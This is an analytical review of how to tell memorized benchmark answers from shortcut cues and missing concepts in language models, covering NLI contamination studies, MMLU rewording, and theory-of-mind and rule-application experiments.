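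Preferring likely answers can be reasonable. Fascendini and colleagues acknowledge, in discussing their riddles, that if nearly every question that sounds like a riddle has a trick, it makes sense to look for one. They reply that, whatever one calls this habit, the models still fail to check whether a particular question needs a trick. This seems a fair criticism of the models' performance, but it doesn't show whether the models stored the answers to individual riddles.

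An effect of frequency could be a stimulus-response link even though it comes in degrees, because a pigeon's learned response also fades gradually as the tone or colour moves away from the one it learned. The wrong answers help distinguish such a link from a preference for likely text. A stimulus-response link brings back the answer to one particular item, while a preference for likely text pulls the answer towards whatever is common and can affect even a coded message that nobody has written before. The cipher results are evidence of a preference for likely text. The riddle results come closer to a stimulus-response link, because the damage depended on how well a model knew the specific riddle.

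Maya's problem is a poor test of whether a model is repeating a stored answer or favoring a common one. Ten is a common answer to school problems, so a model might say 10 for the changed version without ever having seen the original. A better test would change one number in a widely published problem whose answer is something like 8,317. Hardly any other text would make 8,317 a likely guess, so if a model still gave it, a stored answer would be a much better explanation than a preference for common answers.

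## Does robustness depend on having seen the test or on cues in it?

Models sometimes keep giving the right answer after researchers have deleted much of the question. The model may have memorized the item and recognize it from what is left, or the remaining text may contain a shortcut, such as a word that usually goes with one answer. Either would produce the same score on the shortened test, but the model would get different items right.

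| Item | If the model memorized answers | If the model uses a cue |
|---|---|---|
| Seen in training, cue left in | Still right | Still right |
| Seen in training, cue removed | Still right, if enough of the item is left | Wrong |
| Not seen, cue left in | Wrong | Still right |
| Not seen, cue removed | Wrong | Wrong |

Only the two middle rows separate the explanations. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, tested both predictions.

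### Sentences without nouns

They used natural language inference, a task in which a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise makes the hypothesis true (entailment), makes it false (contradiction) or leaves it open (neutral). If the premise is "Maya gave five apples to Tom", then "Tom received some fruit" is an entailment, "Maya never gave Tom anything" is a contradiction, and "Tom was hungry" is neutral. Without nouns, the premise becomes "gave five to" and the contradiction becomes "never gave". A person could hardly judge that pair, but a model that answers "contradiction" whenever it sees "never" would still be right.

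This rule works fairly well on MNLI, a widely used dataset from 2018, because its contradictions often contain a negation. ANLI, a 2020 dataset collected in three rounds, has fewer such cues because people wrote its hypotheses to fool strong models.

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis tested eight large language models, along with RoBERTa, a much smaller and older model that they had trained on MNLI's training examples. They measured how much of its above-chance accuracy each model kept when the text was damaged:

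retained share = 100 × (accuracy on damaged text − chance) ÷ (accuracy on original text − chance)

MNLI items have three possible answers, so chance accuracy is 33.3%. RoBERTa scored 87.8% on the original items and 72.8% with the nouns removed, so it retained (72.8 − 33.3) ÷ (87.8 − 33.3), or 72%, of its accuracy above chance.

Damaged text also pushes models towards a single answer. When nouns were removed, DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the same answer to 87% of MNLI items, and its retained share by raw accuracy was only 22%. For models whose answer scores were available, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis subtracted each answer's average score over all items, which cancels a constant preference for one answer. This correction raised DeepSeek-V4-Pro's retained share to 49%.

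| Model | MNLI, retained without nouns | ANLI, retained without nouns |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 72% | 24% |
| OLMo 3 32B | 70% | 19% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 68% | 14% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 63% | 29% |
| GPT-4o | 56% | 26% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49% | 25% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 47% | 25% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 36% | 23% |
| Grok 4.7 (reasons first) | 43% | 38% |

(The ANLI figure for RoBERTa comes from a larger version with more training data.)

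Every system that answers directly retained more on MNLI (36 to 72%) than on ANLI (14 to 29%). Mistral Large 3, which retained 36% and 23%, is a slight exception to Talman and Chatzikyriakidis's statement that all these systems retained at least twice as much on MNLI. Grok 4.7, the only reasoning model, retained about the same on both. But it answered only 400 items per task, so by a rough calculation its MNLI figure could be off by 12 points in either direction. Showing that reasoning removes the contrast would require results from more reasoning models.

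The contrast fits both explanations, because the models could have memorized more of MNLI. Two details make memorization a less likely explanation. Larger models usually memorize more, as Tirumala and colleagues found, yet OLMo 3 32B retained only two points more on MNLI than the 7B version, which had the same training data. RoBERTa retained the most, and it had learned the task from MNLI's training examples rather than the test items.

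### Three signs of exposure

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis also looked for contamination directly. First, they hid one word of each item and asked Qwen3.8-27B to restore it. It restored 56% of the hidden words in MNLI, but often because the same word appeared in the other sentence of the pair. When they hid only words that appeared nowhere else in the item, the rate fell to 29%. The rates for the three rounds of ANLI were similar (27 to 34%).

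In a similar test, *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* hid words in MMLU questions and had six models restore them. Five of the six restored 50 to 62% of the words exactly. The paper compares this with the near-zero chance of picking the right word at random from the whole vocabulary, but grammar and topic make many words easy to guess. A better baseline would be how often the same models restore words in questions they have never seen.

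The second indicator, Min-K%++, is based on the probabilities a model assigns to the least likely tokens in a text. If even those are fairly high, the model may have been trained on the text. OLMo 3 32B's scores were highest on the first two rounds of ANLI, which use passages from Wikipedia, so they may reflect training on Wikipedia rather than on ANLI. Other indicators have the same weakness. The one in *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning* (2025) came close to 100% for datasets in the training data, but it also reached 60% for some that were only similar to that data.

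The third indicator is an exact search, which is possible for OLMo because its developers publish its training data. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis searched the data of the previous version, OLMo 2, for 13-word sequences from the items. They found 72% of the premises in the first round of ANLI and 71% in the second, but only 21% of those in MNLI. They found 1 to 4% of the longer hypotheses in either dataset. So OLMo's training data probably included much of the text that ANLI's premises come from, but few of the test items themselves.

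*Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) distinguishes three types of contamination: a model may have seen a test item, the document the item was based on, or many items with the same pattern. Keeping a test private prevents only the first type.

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis then compared the accuracy lost on items whose premises they had found with the accuracy lost on the other items. They made 80 comparisons, one for each combination of the four open models, four test sets (MNLI and the three rounds of ANLI) and five kinds of damage. The difference was statistically significant in 7 of them, when chance alone would produce about 4. The differences went in both directions and averaged less than one point.

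That is evidence that having read the premise doesn't help, but a premise contains neither the hypothesis nor the answer. The right test would compare items whose hypotheses were in the training data with items whose hypotheses weren't, but only 10 to 18 hypotheses per dataset were found there. For Qwen and Muse Glimmer, whose training data are not public, the split also relied on another developer's data.

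### Following the cue

The cue explanation predicts that a model will cope best with damage to items whose hypothesis alone reveals the answer. To find such items, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis trained a simple classifier on counts of words and word pairs in the hypothesis. Without the premise, the classifier can't determine whether the hypothesis follows from it, but it still got 54% of MNLI right, compared with 42 to 43% of ANLI.

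They called the items it got right "easy". For OLMo 3 32B, easy MNLI items lost 7.5 points less accuracy than the others when the nouns were removed, 10.2 less when the words were shuffled and 18.1 less when the premise was missing. OLMo 3 7B and Qwen3.8-27B showed the same pattern. When only nouns and verbs were left, the pattern reversed, and easy items lost 2.3 to 4.4 points more than the others. Keeping only nouns and verbs removes function words such as "no" and "of", whose role is more grammatical than descriptive. It also removes "not" and "never", the strongest cues in MNLI.

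Deleting only the adverbs, which in standard tagging software include "not" and "never", had a similar effect. Without adverbs, the four open models retained less on MNLI (73 to 77%) than on ANLI (82 to 84%), whereas without nouns they retained more on MNLI.

But negations also carry meaning. Without "never", "Maya never gave Tom anything" no longer contradicts the premise, so a careful reader would also get the item wrong. The reversal is therefore evidence against models having memorized whole items, but it doesn't show whether a model treats "never" as a cue or understands it. The success without nouns is better evidence that models use cues, because a careful reader could infer little from "gave five to" and "never gave".

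The commercial models didn't show this pattern on MNLI. GPT-4o lost 9.2 points more on easy items than on the others when the nouns were missing. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis say they can't rule out memorization of MNLI in these models, whose training data are unknown. The models may instead use cues that the simple classifier doesn't detect.

### Sentences nobody had seen

The best test in the study used 368 new items. The premises came mostly from Wikipedia text written after 1 September 2026, which none of the models could have seen. Two other models, Llama 4 Maverick and GPT-5.5, wrote hypotheses in two styles. One followed MNLI's original instructions and examples, while the other avoided the best-known cues. Fourteen volunteers labelled the pairs, and Talman and Chatzikyriakidis kept those where the labels matched the intended answer. This left 168 items in MNLI's style and 148 without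 the cues. (The other 52 pair old and new versions of Wikipedia sentences.)

The table shows the range across all eight language models, except that Grok did not take the test with only nouns and verbs.

| New items | Retained without nouns | Retained with only nouns and verbs |
|---|---|---|
| In MNLI's style | 50–75% | 42–59% |
| Without the usual cues | 37–57% | 62–74% |

Every model retained more on the MNLI-style items when the nouns were missing, and every model given the second test retained less on them when the function words were missing. The models can't have memorized these items, so cues are the better explanation. All eight models also retained more on the new MNLI-style items than on MNLI, for instance 72% against 63% for Qwen. If the models had memorized MNLI, they would have retained more on MNLI, unless the stronger cues in the new items hid this effect. The classifier that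 sees only the hypothesis got 65.5% of the new items right, 11 points more than on MNLI.

The new test has its own problems. The hypotheses without cues are longer, so the two styles differ in more than their cues. Most items had only one annotator, and none of the volunteers was a native speaker of English. Some gaps between the styles are also small. For example, DeepSeek-V4-Pro retains 53% on one style and 49% on the other.

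When the text was intact, the models correctly answered 93 to 98% of the items that lacked the usual cues. They could evidently do the inference without those cues, so a model that uses a shortcut on MNLI may still have the ability MNLI is supposed to test.

A third reason answers can survive is that the model has learned the subject. BioASQ is a set of biomedical questions with passages that contain the evidence. Without the passages, five models kept 64 to 89% of their above-chance performance on the yes-or-no questions. A classifier given only the questions did no better than always giving the most common answer, and Talman and Chatzikyriakidis found no sign that the models had memorized the test, so the models had probably learned the biology itself.

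### Word counts that predict the answer

Benchmarks newer than MNLI have cues too. In *Leaving the Barn Door Open for Clever Hans*, Pacchiardi, Cheke and colleagues (2024) tried to predict the correct answers to 19 multiple-choice benchmarks from simple features, mainly counts of words and word pairs. On nine of the benchmarks, Cohen's kappa between the predicted and correct answers was above 0.2, which on a balanced yes-or-no test means more than 60% correct. On two, about corporate lobbying and spatial reasoning, it was above 0.6, or more than 80% correct on such a test.

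This shows that a system could score well without the tested ability, but not that language models do so. Pacchiardi and colleagues therefore compared how 44 language models did on the predictable and unpredictable questions. They found moderate evidence that models from OpenAI, Meta, Mistral AI and Writer did somewhat better on the predictable ones, and little or no evidence of this for models from several other developers. Pacchiardi and colleagues call the result inconclusive, partly because the predictable questions may be easier. They could have tested this by removing the predictive words, as Talman and Chatzikyriakidis did.

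The answer options in a multiple-choice question can also hint at the correct answer. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025) reports that models beat chance even when they see only the options. Their reasoning traces often describe strategies that go beyond simple cues, so a program that counts words would miss some of what the models do.

### Rewording instead of deleting

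The MMLU study, by contrast, treats a loss of accuracy as a sign of memorization. GPT-4o rewrote about 100 questions from six subjects, once as paraphrases with entirely different wording and once with indirect references, which describe a person or thing without naming it. For example, "Napoleon" might become "the emperor who lost at Waterloo". Average accuracy was 61.5% on the original questions, 56.4% on the paraphrases and 54.5% on the indirect references. The lower accuracy on indirect references may be partly due to the extra step of working out who or what is meant.

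The 7.0-point drop in accuracy from the original questions to indirect references is probably too small. It comes from the paper's breakdown by model, while the breakdown by subject gives 11.5 points. The two breakdowns agree exactly on the indirect references but not on the original questions. In the breakdown by model, every accuracy matches a whole number of correct answers out of 96 except the original scores of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, so these two scores are probably wrong. If the subject figures are right, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini averaged about 69% on the original questions, not 56%. GPT-4o's surprising gain of 8.9 points from paraphrasing may therefore also be an error.

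The paper links these drops to the questions' exposure on the web. It reports a web search for nine questions from each of MMLU's 57 subjects, in which a question was flagged if the results contained the correct answer and over 30% of the question's eight-word sequences. This flagged 13.8% of the questions. Law and ethics had the largest drops, and the paper says this matches their high exposure. But the rate it cites for law is for accounting, and the rates it cites for ethics are for philosophy and moral disputes, while the reworded ethics questions came from a separate subject, moral scenarios. None of the six reworded subjects is on the paper's list of the 15 most exposed. Science and mathematics were the most exposed category overall, yet accuracy in mathematics fell by only 5.1 points. So the paper doesn't really show that exposure predicts the drop.

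Paraphrasing can also change answers without any contamination. *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on paraphrased questions and found that answers changed both from right to wrong and from wrong to right. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, GPT-4.1 got 76.3% of the original questions right. Using its most common answer across the wordings made 5.8% of those correct answers wrong and 13.5% of the wrong ones right, a loss of 4.4 points and a gain of 3.2 across all questions. Memorization of the original wording doesn't explain the gains. On GSM8K, however, every model's average accuracy was 3 to 6 points lower on the paraphrases, which could be due to contamination or to clumsier wording.

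Such a drop is easier to interpret when we know whether the model trained on the test. *Contamination Detection for VLMs using Multi-Modal Semantic Perturbation* (2025) compared a clean model that answers questions about images with two copies that had trained on the test. On an altered version of the test, the clean model's accuracy rose by 8 points, while the copies lost 9 and 23 points. The clean model's rise means that the altered test wasn't harder, so the copies' losses are good evidence of contamination. The MMLU study has no clean model to compare with.

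The two 2026 studies measure different things, so they don't conflict. A paraphrase keeps the information needed for the answer, while deleting the nouns removes much of it, so a model that still gets the item right must be using something else. The same model might recognize an MMLU question only in its original wording and also rely on the word "never" in MNLI. The MNLI results therefore don't show that MMLU is free of contamination, and a model that stays accurate without nouns might still do poorly when questions are reworded.

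### New items with a familiar pattern

Comparing seen with unseen items can miss an effect of training. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) split MuSR, a benchmark of reasoning problems told as stories, into two halves and trained OLMo 3 7B on one of them, using worked solutions by a stronger model. The model's accuracy rose from 66% to 88% on that half, and to 87% on the unseen half. Training on new versions of the same problems worked about as well, while training on text that was only similar barely helped.

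A researcher who compared only the two halves would have concluded that the training made no difference. This doesn't happen with every benchmark. On MBPP, a set of programming exercises, training on exact copies raised accuracy from 46% to 63% on the seen half but only to 49% on the unseen half.

The new MNLI-style items have the same limitation. A model can't have memorized them, but it could have learned from other MNLI examples in its training data that "never" suggests contradiction. Angulo and colleagues would count that as contamination by pattern, though Talman and Chatzikyriakidis call it a shortcut. The model may also have learned the cue from ordinary text, where people often use "never" to deny what someone else has said. Since OLMo's training data are public, a researcher could remove the MNLI examples, train a small model on the rest and see whether it still relies on the cue.

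## When does a failure show that a concept is missing?

A wrong answer alone doesn't show that a model lacks a concept, because a memorized answer, a cue or an obstacle in the question can cause the same error. If the concept is missing, the errors should also appear across stories and questions that require it but otherwise have little in common.

Researchers have long had this kind of argument about theory of mind, the ability to reason about what other people believe, want and feel. Psychologists have tested it in children since the 1980s with stories about someone who is mistaken.

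### Two stories about mistaken people

The unexpected-transfer task and the unexpected-contents task are both false-belief tasks. In the unexpected-transfer task, Sally hides a marble in a basket and leaves the room, and Anne moves it to a box while she is gone. The child then says where Sally will look for the marble. The right answer is the basket, and a child who says "the box" has ignored the difference between what Sally knows and what the child knows. In the unexpected-contents task, a child finds sweets in a crayon box and then says what someone who hasn't looked inside will expect to find.

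The psychologist Michal Kosinski gave written versions of these tasks to language models. In his 2023 preprint, GPT-3.5 performed at the level of nine-year-old children. He later extended the study to 11 models, and GPT-4 solved 75% of the tasks, about as many as six-year-olds do, according to *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (Hu, Sosa and Ullman, 2025). Kosinski concluded that either theory of mind had emerged in the models or the tasks don't measure it in people.

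In one of his stories, Sam reads the label on a bag of popcorn that is labeled "chocolate". She has never seen the bag before and can't see what is in it. GPT-3.5 gave a probability of 99% to "chocolate" as the next word after "She believes that the bag is full of". When the text continued with Sam opening the bag and looking inside, it gave 100% to "popcorn". So in this story, at least, its answers distinguished the contents of the bag from Sam's belief about them.

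### The old answer to eight new stories

*Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (Ullman, 2023) changed Kosinski's stories so that the character should no longer hold the false belief. It used the same version of GPT-3.5 as Kosinski and measured the same probabilities. In the second group of stories, John puts a cat in a basket and leaves, and Mark moves the cat to a box.

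| Change to the story | What the character should now believe | Probability of that answer | Probability of the old answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bag is transparent | Popcorn | 0% | 95% |
| Sam cannot read | Nothing in particular | – | 98% |
| A friend has told Sam about the popcorn, and she believes it | Popcorn | 2% | 97% |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | Popcorn | 10% | 87% |
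| The cat's containers are transparent | Box | 0% | 94% |
| The cat sits *on* the basket, then *on* the box, and John looks around | Box | 0% | 97% |
| Mark phones John to say he will move the cat | Box | 0% | 97% |
| The question is about Mark, who moved the cat | Box | 1% | 99% |

These edits change the meaning, but GPT-3.5 kept the old answer every time. It could have memorized the answer, or it could have used two shortcuts, "people believe the label" and "people look where the thing was first". Ullman concludes that the model hadn't learned anything like theory of mind, and he argues that failures of this kind should outweigh a high average score.

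Some of the stories are better tests than others. If Sam can neither read nor see into the bag, the sentence "She believes that the bag is full of" has no right ending. The story about Mark says that he and John "don't know what happened in the room when they were away". That is true of whatever happened after Mark left, but a reader could easily take it to mean that Mark doesn't know about the cat. The stories with the transparent bag and the cat in plain view have neither problem.

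Ullman also asked a second question about each story, and the answers weren't always consistent with the first ones. With the transparent bag, GPT-3.5 gave a 95% probability to Sam believing that it held chocolate. But when the text said that Sam was delighted to have found the bag and "loves eating", the model preferred "popcorn" to "chocolate" by 58% to 36%. In the last cat story, it gave 99% to Mark thinking that the cat was in the basket but only 54% to him looking there. If both answers came from a single estimate of the character's belief, they should agree much more closely. The mismatch is better evidence against a working concept of belief than either answer alone, though it comes from one model and one story per change.

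An earlier version of Ullman's paper reported that making the bag transparent also flipped the model's answer about what Sam loves eating. Ullman later traced this flip to an accidental double space before "Sam finds the bag". With the extra space, the model preferred "chocolate" to "popcorn" by 53% to 39%. (The paper labels both figures "chocolate", but the second must be popcorn.) A double space doesn't change what anyone in the story believes, so this flip is prompt sensitivity in the narrow sense and can't count as evidence about theory of mind.

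The space changed the odds of popcorn against chocolate from 58:36 to 39:53, a factor of about 2.2. An effect of that size could explain other failures only where the two answers were close, which they were not on the question about Sam's belief. A printed 0% means less than half a percent, so "chocolate" led by at least 190 to 1, and an equal shift toward popcorn would still leave it ahead by more than 80 to 1. But a stray space could reverse the answer about where Mark will look, which had a probability of only 54%.

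### More stories and a newer model

Eight stories is a small sample, so in *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?*, Shapira, Levy and colleagues (2023) altered Kosinski's stories much as Ullman had, for a total of 183 test items. They gave these to several GPT models as multiple-choice questions. GPT-4 answered 97.5% of the questions correctly on the original transfer stories, but 0% when the containers were transparent or the object was *on* something instead of *in* it.

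A model that merely lacks the concept needed to predict where a character will look should be right about half the time when there are two places to choose from. To score zero, it must have some bias toward the wrong place, such as a memorized answer or a habit learned from stories about mistaken people. These scores therefore suggest such a bias, which may or may not stem from a missing concept.

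However, GPT-4 was right 83.3% of the time on one alteration, in which someone told the character that the object had moved. A rule that the character is always mistaken would have failed there as well. GPT-4 apparently changed its answer when the character heard about the move but not when the character could see the result. If that holds up, the model has trouble inferring what a character believes from what the character can see, rather than trouble with belief in general.

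The transfer part has only 73 items, though, divided between the originals and four alterations. The small samples matter most for the comparison with older models. Shapira and colleagues describe a decline from text-davinci-002, an earlier GPT model, to GPT-4. Text-davinci-002 was right 71.4% of the time on the "on" stories and 66.7% on the transparent containers, but 71.4% could be 5 out of 7 or 10 out of 14, which is easy to get by guessing. On questions about the person who moved the object, however, text-davinci-002 scored 93.8%, which is hard to explain by guessing, and GPT-4 scored 68.8%.

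If newer models really did get worse on the altered stories while getting better on the originals, a missing concept would be an odd explanation, because the newer models would have had to lose a concept that older ones had. Shapira and colleagues suggest two other explanations. People seldom write down the obvious, so text about beliefs is mostly about surprising ones, and a model trained on it will favour surprising endings. Training on human feedback may also teach a model to treat every detail of a prompt as important, including a label that no longer matters.

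The study also included stories in which the label is correct, to check that the models didn't always pick the false answer. Most models did well on these, which rules out that shortcut but not a more likely one, always answering with whatever the label says. A model that did this would be right whenever the label is true. When the label is false, it would be right if the bag is opaque and wrong if the bag is transparent.

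Tests that look different give better evidence of a wider problem. On ToMi, a set of computer-generated stories about people moving objects between rooms and containers, GPT-3.5 answered about 70% of all questions correctly but only 46% of those about false beliefs. GPT-4 scored 27% on a set of stories about social blunders, in which someone says something without realizing who is listening. It would have scored higher by always giving the most common answer. The blunder stories have no labels or baskets, so memory of the Sally-Anne story can't explain GPT-4's errors. But the stories also require much besides theory of mind, such as recognizing that a remark is tactless.

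### Which inference fails?

A transparent bag adds steps to the task. To work out what Sam believes is in the bag, the model first has to infer that she can see into it, that she does look, and that she recognizes popcorn. Pi, Vadaparty and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, tested these steps separately by writing each one into the story and checking whether the model then answered correctly.

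They used 14 stories with transparent containers. In one, Anna finds a container of ice cream labeled "jam", reads the label and is delighted. The model then chooses whether she loves eating ice cream or jam. They sampled 20 answers per story, or 280 for each version, with a limit of 30 tokens. Guessing would score about 50%.

| What the story says | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| The container is "transparent" | 22% | 20% |
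| The container is "see-through" | 19% | 20% |
| It is transparent, and anyone can see inside | 19% | 20% |
| She looks at the container, then reads the label | 33% | 36% |
| She reads the label, then looks at the container | 37% | 40% |
| ...and recognizes what is inside | 54% | 90% |
| ...and recognizes what the label says | Not tested | 27% |
| ...and visualizes what is inside | Not tested | 56% |

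Telling the models what "transparent" implies made no difference, which suggests that misunderstanding the word wasn't the problem. Saying that Anna looks at the container helped somewhat, and saying that she recognizes the contents brought GPT-4 to 90%. The improvement appeared in 13 of the 14 stories, so it doesn't seem to come from a lucky change of wording.

Pi and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 does more than match patterns, and their experiment is convincing on this point. The version that adds "recognizes what is inside" keeps the misleading label and nearly all the text of the standard story. If GPT-4 were repeating a memorized answer because the stories are similar, one extra sentence should not have changed its answer.

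It is much less certain that the result rules out a conceptual gap. GPT-4 failed to infer by itself that someone who looks at a thing knows what it is, and Pi and colleagues themselves say that this inference is arguably a central part of theory of mind. The helpful sentence also nearly gives away the answer, because it states what Anna knows and the model only has to carry that forward. Similarly, a pupil who solves Maya's problem after someone explains that giving apples away means subtracting them has shown that they can subtract, but not that they understand giving.

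Part of the gain may come simply from mentioning the inside of the container again. The phrase "visualizes what is inside" raised GPT-4's score from 40% to 56%, even though it doesn't establish what Anna knows, and she might be picturing jam. The stories also place Anna's delight right after she reads the label, which suggests that the label pleased her. The sentence about recognizing the contents comes between the two and changes what she seems delighted about. Pi and colleagues tested looking before reading but not recognizing before reading, which would have shown how much the order matters.

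### What altered stories add to the task

Ullman's later review with Hu and Sosa argues that the two sides of the debate often measure different things. When a person sees someone act, they infer a mental state, M, by a mental process, f. A model given the same action infers M′ by a process f′. One can ask whether M = M′, meaning that the model gives the same answers as people, or whether f = f′, meaning that it reaches them in the same way. Kosinski's evidence is about the answers, while Ullman altered the stories to learn about the process. He reasoned that if f and f′ were the same, the model's answers should also match people's in an unfamiliar story.

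That reasoning is sound, but it doesn't work in reverse. Different answers to an altered story show that something in the two processes differs, but the difference may have nothing to do with belief. The reader of a transparent-bag story has to know how plastic behaves and keep track of more facts. Hu and colleagues call these auxiliary demands and point out that people also make more mistakes on such stories, though fewer than the models do. Developmental psychologists had the same problem with children. When they simplified the false-belief task, some younger children who fail the usual version showed signs of understanding false beliefs.

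Writing a scene down can also change it. A child who watches a puppet show sees the label along with everything else, but a writer who mentions the label presumably had a reason to. In one of Shapira and colleagues' stories, a hard drive holds audio files, "yet, confusingly", its label says "video files", and the new engineer's boss tells her to ignore the label. The word "confusingly" already suggests that someone will be confused, so a model that predicts a confused engineer has arguably followed the hint. Hu and colleagues therefore recommend control questions that make the same auxiliary demands but don't require theory of mind.

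Success can mislead in the same way. Suppose Anne leaves her fork in the kitchen and Sally moves it to the bedroom. A model may predict that Anne will look in the kitchen just because forks are usually in kitchens. Swapping the two rooms would expose this. Success on Ullman's stories is also weaker evidence now than it would have been in 2023, because the stories have been public since then and developers may have trained models on them. The results here are for models from 2022 and 2023, and a fair test of a current model needs unpublished stories.

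### Stating a concept and using it

A missing concept may also show in a gap between what a model can state and what it can do. Mancoridis and colleagues describe one example, potemkin understanding, in which a model defines a concept correctly and then misapplies it. The correct definition is less informative than the misapplication, since definitions of common concepts are all over the web. The failure rate also needs a baseline. If a model that has the concept still misapplies it one time in ten, then one failure in ten after a correct definition isn't evidence that the concept is missing.

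*Position* (Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues, 2025) argues that most theory-of-mind benchmarks for language models are broken. It reports a similar split in the game Rock, Paper, Scissors, with an opponent that made the same move 100 times in a row. After a few rounds, anyone who noticed the pattern would play the winning move every time. Riemer and colleagues measured how often the model correctly predicted the opponent's next move, which they call literal theory of mind, and how well it played, which they call functional theory of mind.

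They scored the play by regret, the average difference per round between the best possible reward and the reward the model got. A win is worth 1, a tie 0 and a loss −1. The best reply earns 1 every round, and a player who chooses at random averages 0, so its regret is 1.

| Player | Correct predictions | Regret if it acted on its predictions | Actual regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B, base | 96.8% | 0.05 | 0.97 |
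| Llama 2 70B, chat | 92.1% | 0.12 | 0.86 |
| Mixtral | 96.7% | 0.05 | 0.54 |
| A simple learning program | 97.4% | 0.04 | 0.08 |

The base version of Llama 2 predicted almost every move but played about as well as if it had chosen its own moves at random. Riemer and colleagues conclude from such results that good predictions are little evidence of whether a model can adapt to a partner, and they are surely right about that.

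It is harder to say what the model lacked. Predicting "Rock" after a long list of "Rock" requires no idea of an opponent, and the simple program, which only counts earlier moves, predicted best. The high prediction scores may therefore overstate what the models knew. Playing each move a third of the time is also the textbook strategy for this game, because no opponent can exploit it. A model that had learned this strategy would play badly against an opponent who always plays "Rock", because it would be applying a familiar procedure where it doesn't fit, much like using ordinary addition in a base-9 problem.

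### The letter and the purpose of a rule

Studies of rules come closer to testing one concept in several ways, and their results are more favourable to the models. Suppose an apartment bans shoes to keep the floor clean. Someone in dirty boots violates both the text of the rule and its purpose, and someone barefoot with clean feet violates neither. The hard cases are someone in brand-new shoes, who violates only the text, and someone with very dirty bare feet, who violates only the purpose. People weigh both text and purpose when they judge whether someone broke the rule.

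In *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models*, an extended version of their 2025 paper on rule application, Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan (2026) asked whether models do the same with unpublished cases. They took four published sets of cases and wrote a matching new set for each. In one published case, a restaurant's rule is "No Dogs Permitted" and a customer brings a naughty monkey. In the new version, the rule is "Dogs are forbidden" and the customer has a squawking parrot. They gave the cases to 115 people and ran them 240 times on each of four models, GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus, Gemini Pro and Llama 3.2 90B. The models' training data ended before the new cases existed.

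Text and purpose both affected every model's judgments, on old and new cases. The new cases closely resemble the old ones, so this alone doesn't rule out memorized answers that generalize to similar cases. An unintended difference between the two sets is better evidence against memorization. Nunes and colleagues had meant the sets to be equivalent, but people gave the text slightly less weight in the new cases, and so did all four models. The models also gave purpose more weight. If they had been relying on memories of the published answers that faded with the new cases, both effects should have weakened. It is hard to see how stored answers could produce a shift that nobody had published or expected.

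A second experiment, with newer and smaller models, varied the system prompt (the standing instructions that come before a question) and reversed the answer scale so that 7 meant "strongly disagree" instead of "strongly agree". Changing the system prompt doesn't change the right answer, but reversing the scale moves it to the other end. Earlier research had found that models tend to pick the same number on a reversed scale, but these models mostly didn't. The median correlation between their average judgments and those of people was 0.91, and the lowest was 0.78. The new cases were online by this time, so only the first experiment supports the claim about unseen material.

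### Four seconds to answer

Nunes and colleagues also tested response time limits and delays, which should affect people but not a model. In a 2023 study, people who had to answer within 4 seconds relied more on a rule's purpose, while those who had to wait 15 seconds relied more on its text, probably because the wait let them suppress a first moral reaction. A model that replies with a single token does the same amount of computing per input token whether the prompt mentions 4 seconds or 15. If mentioning the time still shifts its answers in the human direction, the model may well be reproducing the published result.

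The reminder had no detectable effect on GPT-4o or Llama. When only a rule's text was broken, Gemini classified the case as a violation 54% of the time under time pressure and 70% with the delay, and Claude 3's rate rose from 89% to 98%. Both increases match the direction in which people's judgments shift. But when only the purpose was broken, Gemini's answers hardly changed, and Claude 3's moved in the opposite direction from people's. Among the newer models, Claude 4.5 Haiku and Gemini 3 Flash reproduced the human pattern, while GPT-5 Mini and Qwen 3 gave purpose more weight after the delay.

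Nunes and colleagues read the first set of results as evidence against memorization but concede that the second set raises the suspicion again, at least for some smaller models. They add that these shifts appeared only with some system prompts, while the effects of text and purpose appeared every time.

Neither outcome of this clever test is as informative as it sounds. If the reminder doesn't change a model's answers, that may reflect an understanding that the reminder doesn't matter, or the model may just have given it little weight. If the answers do change, the model may be following its instructions, since the researchers told the models to act as participants in a study, and hurried participants do answer differently. General knowledge that people in a hurry go with their gut would be enough to produce the change, without any memory of the 2023 paper. The researchers used only published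 cases. If they had also added the reminder to new cases, a shift on the published ones alone would have pointed to memory.

In their last experiment, Nunes and colleagues gave models more actual computing by raising the reasoning setting from low to medium to high. Three of the five models, including GPT-5.5, showed no detectable change. In Claude Sonnet 5, the text of the rule had less influence as effort increased, whereas a delay increases its influence on people. Nunes and colleagues conclude that the models apply rules fluently and don't need to deliberate. With 60 runs per setting, they could have missed a small effect. In a side check, Sonnet produced a reasoning trace for only 3 of 24 answers at the highest setting, so "high effort" may not have meant much extra reasoning.

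### Separating a missing concept from its neighbours

To show that a concept is missing, a researcher has to vary everything else. For the transparent bag, four short questions would cover much of this. The table gives the expected answers from three invented models. One lacks the idea that people believe what they see, one lacks the idea that the contents of a transparent bag are visible, and one always answers with the label if the bag has one.

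| Question | No link from seeing to believing | Doesn't know "transparent" | Answers with the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can a person outside a transparent bag see the popcorn in it? | Right | Wrong | Right |
| Sam opens a paper bag labelled "chocolate" and sees popcorn. What does she believe is in it? | Wrong | Right | Wrong |
| A friend says that a box holds pens. Sam opens it and sees keys. What does she believe is in it? | Wrong | Right | Right |
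| Sam looks at a transparent bag labelled "chocolate" and recognizes the popcorn. What does she believe is in it? | Right | Right | Wrong |

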